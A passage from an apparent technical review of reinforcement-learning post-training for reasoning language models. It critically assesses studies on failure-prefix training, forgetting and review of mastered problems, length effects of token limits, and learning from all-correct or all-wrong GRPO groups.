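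Training from wrong beginnings also teaches a model to recover from a bad start. Starting from the first 30% of a wrong solution lowered the failure-prefix model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.2% to 53.7%, while the accuracy of the model trained on medium problems fell from 63.3% to 40.8%. However, the failure-prefix model also became slightly worse at using a good start. The first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 10.0 for the model trained on medium problems.

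### What the search for failures costs

Screening both collections took about 1.5 million rollouts (47,800 problems with 32 attempts each), although the medium problems came from the same screening. To find good starting points for the 1,000 chosen problems, testing nine cuts with 32 continuations each took another 288,000 rollouts. That is more than four times the number used in training, which needed at most 64,000 to reach its best result, at step 400, although the continuations are shorter than full solutions.

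The search also gets harder as the model improves. After step 400, more training from the same cuts brought no gain, so Kim and colleagues looked for new mistakes, with up to 128 attempts per problem. They found none on 440 of the 1,000 problems, which used 56,320 rollouts. If every pass rate had stayed at 31/32, about 17 problems would have gone 128 attempts without a mistake. Some of the 440 were probably easier than the first screening suggested, but training from wrong beginnings also seems to have made the model more reliable on the original questions. Training from new cuts for the other problems raised the average from 43.4% to 44.0%.

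When medium problems are available, a trainer would do better to use them, because they gave almost the same gain without having to search for cuts. Kim and colleagues designed their method for a dataset in which every problem is saturated. The cut doesn't have to be very precise. Aiming for a success rate of 75% instead of 50% still gave 43.1%, and aiming for 25% gave 43.3%.

Making sampling more random takes fewer resources and can also find failures. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, for problems whose groups have stopped producing a signal. This needs no stored solutions, but some of the extra mistakes may be slips that the model would never make at its normal temperature.

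### Does a model forget what it stops practising?

Nguyen and colleagues saw models forget easy problems during long training on hard ones, and Wang and colleagues return 1% of removed easy problems after each pass as a precaution. Li reports a more dramatic result from a small student project in *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a Stanford course report. Li trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to combine three or four given numbers into a target value. An adaptive curriculum weighted each problem by 0.05 + p(1−p), so a mastered problem (p = 1) was a sixth as likely to come up as one at p = 0.5. On the easier test problems, those with three numbers, accuracy was 0.549 with the curriculum and 0.742 with uniform sampling.

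Li's explanation for the difference, catastrophic forgetting, fits the data poorly. Forgetting through lack of practice should mainly affect easy problems, but accuracy was 26% lower than with uniform sampling on both the easy problems and the four-number problems (0.248 compared with 0.334 on the latter). The model's overall accuracy rose from 0.306 before reinforcement learning to 0.393 after the adaptive run, so it may simply have learned less than it would have with uniform sampling.

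The sampler also did little to avoid easy problems. It gave every untried problem a weight of 4, 80 times the weight of a mastered one, so the model kept getting new three-number problems. The project ran each method once and tested on only 50 problems. It shows that an adaptive curriculum can go wrong, but it is weak evidence that a lack of easy problems was the cause.

### Reviewing mastered problems

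A larger experiment gives better evidence. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on problems that combine images and text. It counts a problem as mastered when all eight of its rollouts are correct. Its method, ReMind, puts some mastered problems in a queue. Every fifth step, ReMind replaces 10% of the batch with queued problems, and the model writes new solutions to them. A problem leaves the queue if all its rollouts are correct again and goes to the back if any are wrong.

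These reviews made up about 2% of the training problems and 3% of the running time. ReMind's average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 64.06%, compared with 60.25% for plain GRPO, and three more ReMind runs all came within 0.2 points of 64.06%. Adding ReMind to DAPO raised the average by 3.4 points, and adding it to VCRL, a curriculum that favours problems with high reward variance, raised it by 1.5. The VCRL result suggests that a trainer who concentrates on medium problems can still gain from occasionally reviewing mastered ones.

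More review did not consistently raise the average, which was 62.98% with 1% review, 63.19% with 4% and 62.83% with 10%. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger amounts of review displace new problems. A few easy problems were apparently enough, as one would also expect if easy problems largely overlap.

It is less clear that preventing forgetting explains the gain:

- Of 1,275 reviews, 21% produced a mixed group. Qin and colleagues count these as regressions, but a problem with a constant pass rate of 0.97 would produce a mixed group of eight 22% of the time.
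- Only mixed groups change the model, so the reviews that taught it anything made up about 0.4% of all groups. A gain of nearly four points from so few is surprising.
- Reviewing random problems from earlier in the run, mastered or not, gave 62.92%. Reviewing random mastered ones gave 62.40%. Much of the gain may therefore come from seeing any problem again.

In a more direct test, training started from one checkpoint, and the model reviewed the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The share of these problems that the model solved 16 times out of 16 was lower when review was delayed, and the gap grew with the length of the delay. This is good evidence that mastery fades and that review slows the loss.

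But the loss is modest. Qin and colleagues took problems that had passed a review by step 200 and tested them again at a later checkpoint. The model trained with ReMind failed at least one of 16 attempts on 11.5% of them, compared with 15.3% for a model trained with plain GRPO. So without any review, the model still solved about 85% of these problems on all 16 attempts, which supports Khatri and colleagues' view that an easy problem usually stays easy.

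The comparison with plain GRPO doesn't test removal either. Plain GRPO made one pass through the data, so it normally visited each problem once, whether easy or hard. The comparison instead shows the value of ReMind's second visit. The timing of that visit may matter, since validation accuracy was 0.539 after one pass with ReMind but 0.497 after two full passes of plain GRPO.

### Which successes does training erase?

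Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, measured forgetting problem by problem. If m(q, t) is the pass rate on problem q at checkpoint t, the unrecovered loss is the average gap between the best pass rate so far and the current one:

$$\mathcal{F}(t) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_{\tau \le t} m(q,\tau) - m(q,t)\Big].$$

Accuracy can rise while this loss grows if the model gains more on some problems than it loses on others. When Qwen3-8B-Base trained on mathematics with Dr. GRPO's advantages, its accuracy rose from 23.7% to 34.4%, but the unrecovered loss reached 17.5 points.

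To find the cause, Shen and colleagues collected the correct solutions from mixed groups in a reinforcement learning run and trained new copies of the starting model to imitate them. They trained one copy on the solutions in their original order and another on the same solutions shuffled. Across six combinations of model and task, the unrecovered loss averaged 8.2 points in the original order and 4.2 when shuffled. The order matters because problems enter the update when the model begins to solve them and drop out once the model always solves them, so training gradually stops covering what the model learned early.

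A second version of the experiment counts against this argument for keeping easy problems. Shen and colleagues repeated it with the solutions from all-correct groups included, so mastered problems stayed in the training data. The average loss with the original order was 8.3 points, no lower than before. So forgetting can't be caused mainly by mastered problems dropping out of the update, at least when a model learns by imitation.

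In mathematics and programming, the losses were largest on problems that the starting model solved 10% to 25% of the time. On a set of logic puzzles, they were largest on those it had never solved. Qin and colleagues similarly found that review helped most on problems that the starting model solved less than half the time. Models mainly lose abilities that were weak to begin with or that they acquired during training.

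Shen and colleagues reduced the losses with replay. They stored correct solutions throughout the run and added a small term to each update that trained the model to imitate them. For Qwen3-8B-Base, this cut the unrecovered loss from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3% and pass@64 from 68.8% to 75.5%. Pass@64 improved in all eight settings they tried, and pass@1 in seven.

This success doesn't justify keeping easy problems in training, though. Replay selects problems in proportion to 1 − p, with p taken from the latest group of rollouts, so it never selects a problem whose latest group was all correct. ReMind reviews exactly those problems. Since both methods helped, retention may depend less on easy problems than on returning to something the model learned earlier. A trainer could drop saturated problems and still replay solutions that were hard to find.

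### Do easy problems keep solutions short?

Easy problems usually have short solutions, so if a trainer removes them, most of the solutions that earn a reward will be long. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shorter but not Worse* that the model then learns to write at length even when a problem doesn't require it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on a set with a large share of moderately easy problems, removing only the problems that the model had solved in all 16 attempts. A second stage used harder problems. The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens per solution.

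| Test | Starting model | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 21,090 tokens | 60.0%, 10,604 | 70.0%, 9,368 |
| MATH-500 | 97.6%, 5,466 | 95.0%, 3,575 | 95.2%, 3,162 |
| GSM-Plus (grade-school problems) | 89.1%, 1,792 | 89.2%, 2,124 | 89.0%, 1,893 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 61.7%, 11,491 | 63.9%, 6,270 | 68.6%, 5,712 |

Solutions to AIME problems became less than half as long, and the model ended up solving one fewer question out of 30. The rise in average accuracy is less meaningful because it comes from one set of olympiad problems, on which the starting model scored 4.6%, although a weaker model with 3 billion parameters scored 35%. The starting model probably ran out of space or gave answers that the grader could not use. On the other five benchmarks, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

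The experiment can't show that easy problems caused the shortening, because it had no comparison run without them. A simpler explanation is the limit of 16,384 tokens per rollout during training. The starting model needed more than that for an average AIME problem, and at first over 15% of training rollouts hit the limit. An unfinished solution earns no reward, so the limit penalized length on every problem, easy or hard. Solutions to the grade-school problems became slightly longer, and a limit that only affects long solutions explains this better than the idea that easy problems taught the model to be brief.

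The argument about filtering also has a gap. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so training on problems with long solutions doesn't by itself reward length. Solutions grow only if longer attempts succeed more often than shorter ones at the same problem. This may well happen on hard problems, but on easy ones the wrong attempts are often the rambling ones, so removing easy problems could remove some of the pressure to be brief. Bounhar and colleagues add that each further token can only lower the average uncertainty about the final answer or leave it unchanged. That is true of any text, including padding, and greater certainty doesn't make an answer correct.

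When Kim and colleagues trained models only on problems with a pass rate of 0.5, solutions became slightly shorter. These runs had a length limit of 6,000 tokens, so a limit may be enough to prevent long solutions even without easy problems.

### Learning from groups without a mistake

Groups with no wrong rollout are the hardest case for the signal-loss hypothesis, since GRPO learns nothing from them. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, propose a way to use them. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups unchanged. In an all-correct group, it gives the token at position t the advantage

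$$A_t = \alpha H_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at that point and α is usually 0.1. In an all-wrong group, the advantage is $-\alpha(\max_k H_k - H_t)$, so uncertain tokens receive the smallest penalty. The idea is that high entropy marks the points where a solution could have gone another way. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced 5% of a solution's tokens at random. Replacing the most uncertain tokens lowered accuracy over 3.5 times as much as replacing the least uncertain ones.

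Le and colleagues compared RL-ZVP with two filters, dynamic sampling and GRESO. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the number of rollouts relative to GRPO.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1%, 1.0 times | 49.9%, 1.0 times |
| Dynamic sampling, similar rollouts | 30.6%, 1.0 | 35.1%, 1.5 |
| Dynamic sampling, same number of updates | 32.9%, 2.5 | 49.6%, 5.3 |
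| GRESO, same number of updates | 32.4%, 1.6 | 49.0%, 4.0 |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9%, 1.0 | 55.1%, 1.0 |

The large gap for the 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about easy problems. That model initially solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so nearly all its zero-variance groups contained only wrong answers. With a similar number of rollouts, dynamic sampling made only 32 updates, while RL-ZVP made 1,056. The smaller model is the better test, because its all-correct groups became more common as it improved. On that model, RL-ZVP scored 1.0 point higher than dynamic sampling while using 40% as many rollouts. In separate experiments by Qin and colleagues, RL-ZVP beat GRPO by 1.6 points.

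To measure the effect of each kind of group separately, Le and colleagues switched off parts of the method for the smaller model. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 46.8% with GRPO, 47.8% with only the all-correct groups added, 47.3% with only the all-wrong groups and 49.9% with both. Adding all-correct groups to the all-wrong ones raised the average by 2.7 points, but nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The gain was 0.5 points or less on each of the other two benchmarks. The result also depends on α, since the method was no better than GRPO at 0.05 and worse at 0.3.

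### What an all-correct group can teach

Rewarding every rollout in an all-correct group with +1 brought almost nothing, with an average of 46.9% when Le and colleagues used plain +1 and −1 for the two kinds of group. The algebra of gradients explains why. All G rollouts are correct with probability $p^G$, and the mean score of a correct rollout is (1−p) times the contrast $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ between correct and wrong ones. The expected update from all-correct groups is therefore

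$$p^G(1-p)\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

For groups of eight, this is largest at p = 0.89 and zero at p = 1. All-correct groups can make a model more reliable on a problem it still sometimes fails, but they only add noise on a problem it never fails. This is also true with RL-ZVP's entropy weights, apart from side effects of clipping and dividing by solution length, because the entropy at each point is fixed before the model picks the next token.

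At p = 0.9, a reward of +1 would add about 55% to Dr. GRPO's expected update, but with far more noise. RL-ZVP's advantages are much smaller, averaging 0.05 if entropy averages 0.5. Its success over plain rewards may therefore come from smaller updates rather than from the choice of tokens. A run with a constant advantage of 0.05 would distinguish these explanations, but Le and colleagues do not report one.

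*Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that entropy is a poor guide to which tokens deserve credit, because a model can be uncertain both when it makes a mistake and when it explores usefully. Its method, CPO, uses a contrastive signal to estimate whether each token is correct. CPO did 3.2% better on average than the entropy-based method when both were trained only on zero-variance groups.

Another option is to correct the baseline. If the baseline were a problem's true pass rate, say 0.9, every rollout in an all-correct group would get an advantage of +0.1. Shen and colleagues approximated this on programming tasks by averaging each problem's last 64 or 128 results. Accuracy improved, but the model still forgot more than it did with replay. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* adds imaginary rewards to a group. For example, adding one imaginary 0 to eight 1s lowers the mean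 to 0.89 and gives each correct rollout a small positive advantage. The method cut the rate of groups without a usable advantage by about 60%, but this follows almost directly from adding the rewards and does not show that the new updates are useful.

A better baseline recovers less than one would expect from the number of all-correct groups, because correct rollouts in mixed groups already get extra credit that makes up for most of what all-correct groups leave out. The main benefit of a better baseline is therefore less noise.

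An all-correct group contains no wrong answers, so the model can't learn from one, whatever baseline is used. The check covers only the final answer, and *ERPO* (2026) notes that a solution can earn a reward despite an invalid step. If that step often leads to wrong answers, it loses probability in a mixed group, but an update on an all-correct group can reinforce it along with the rest of the solution.
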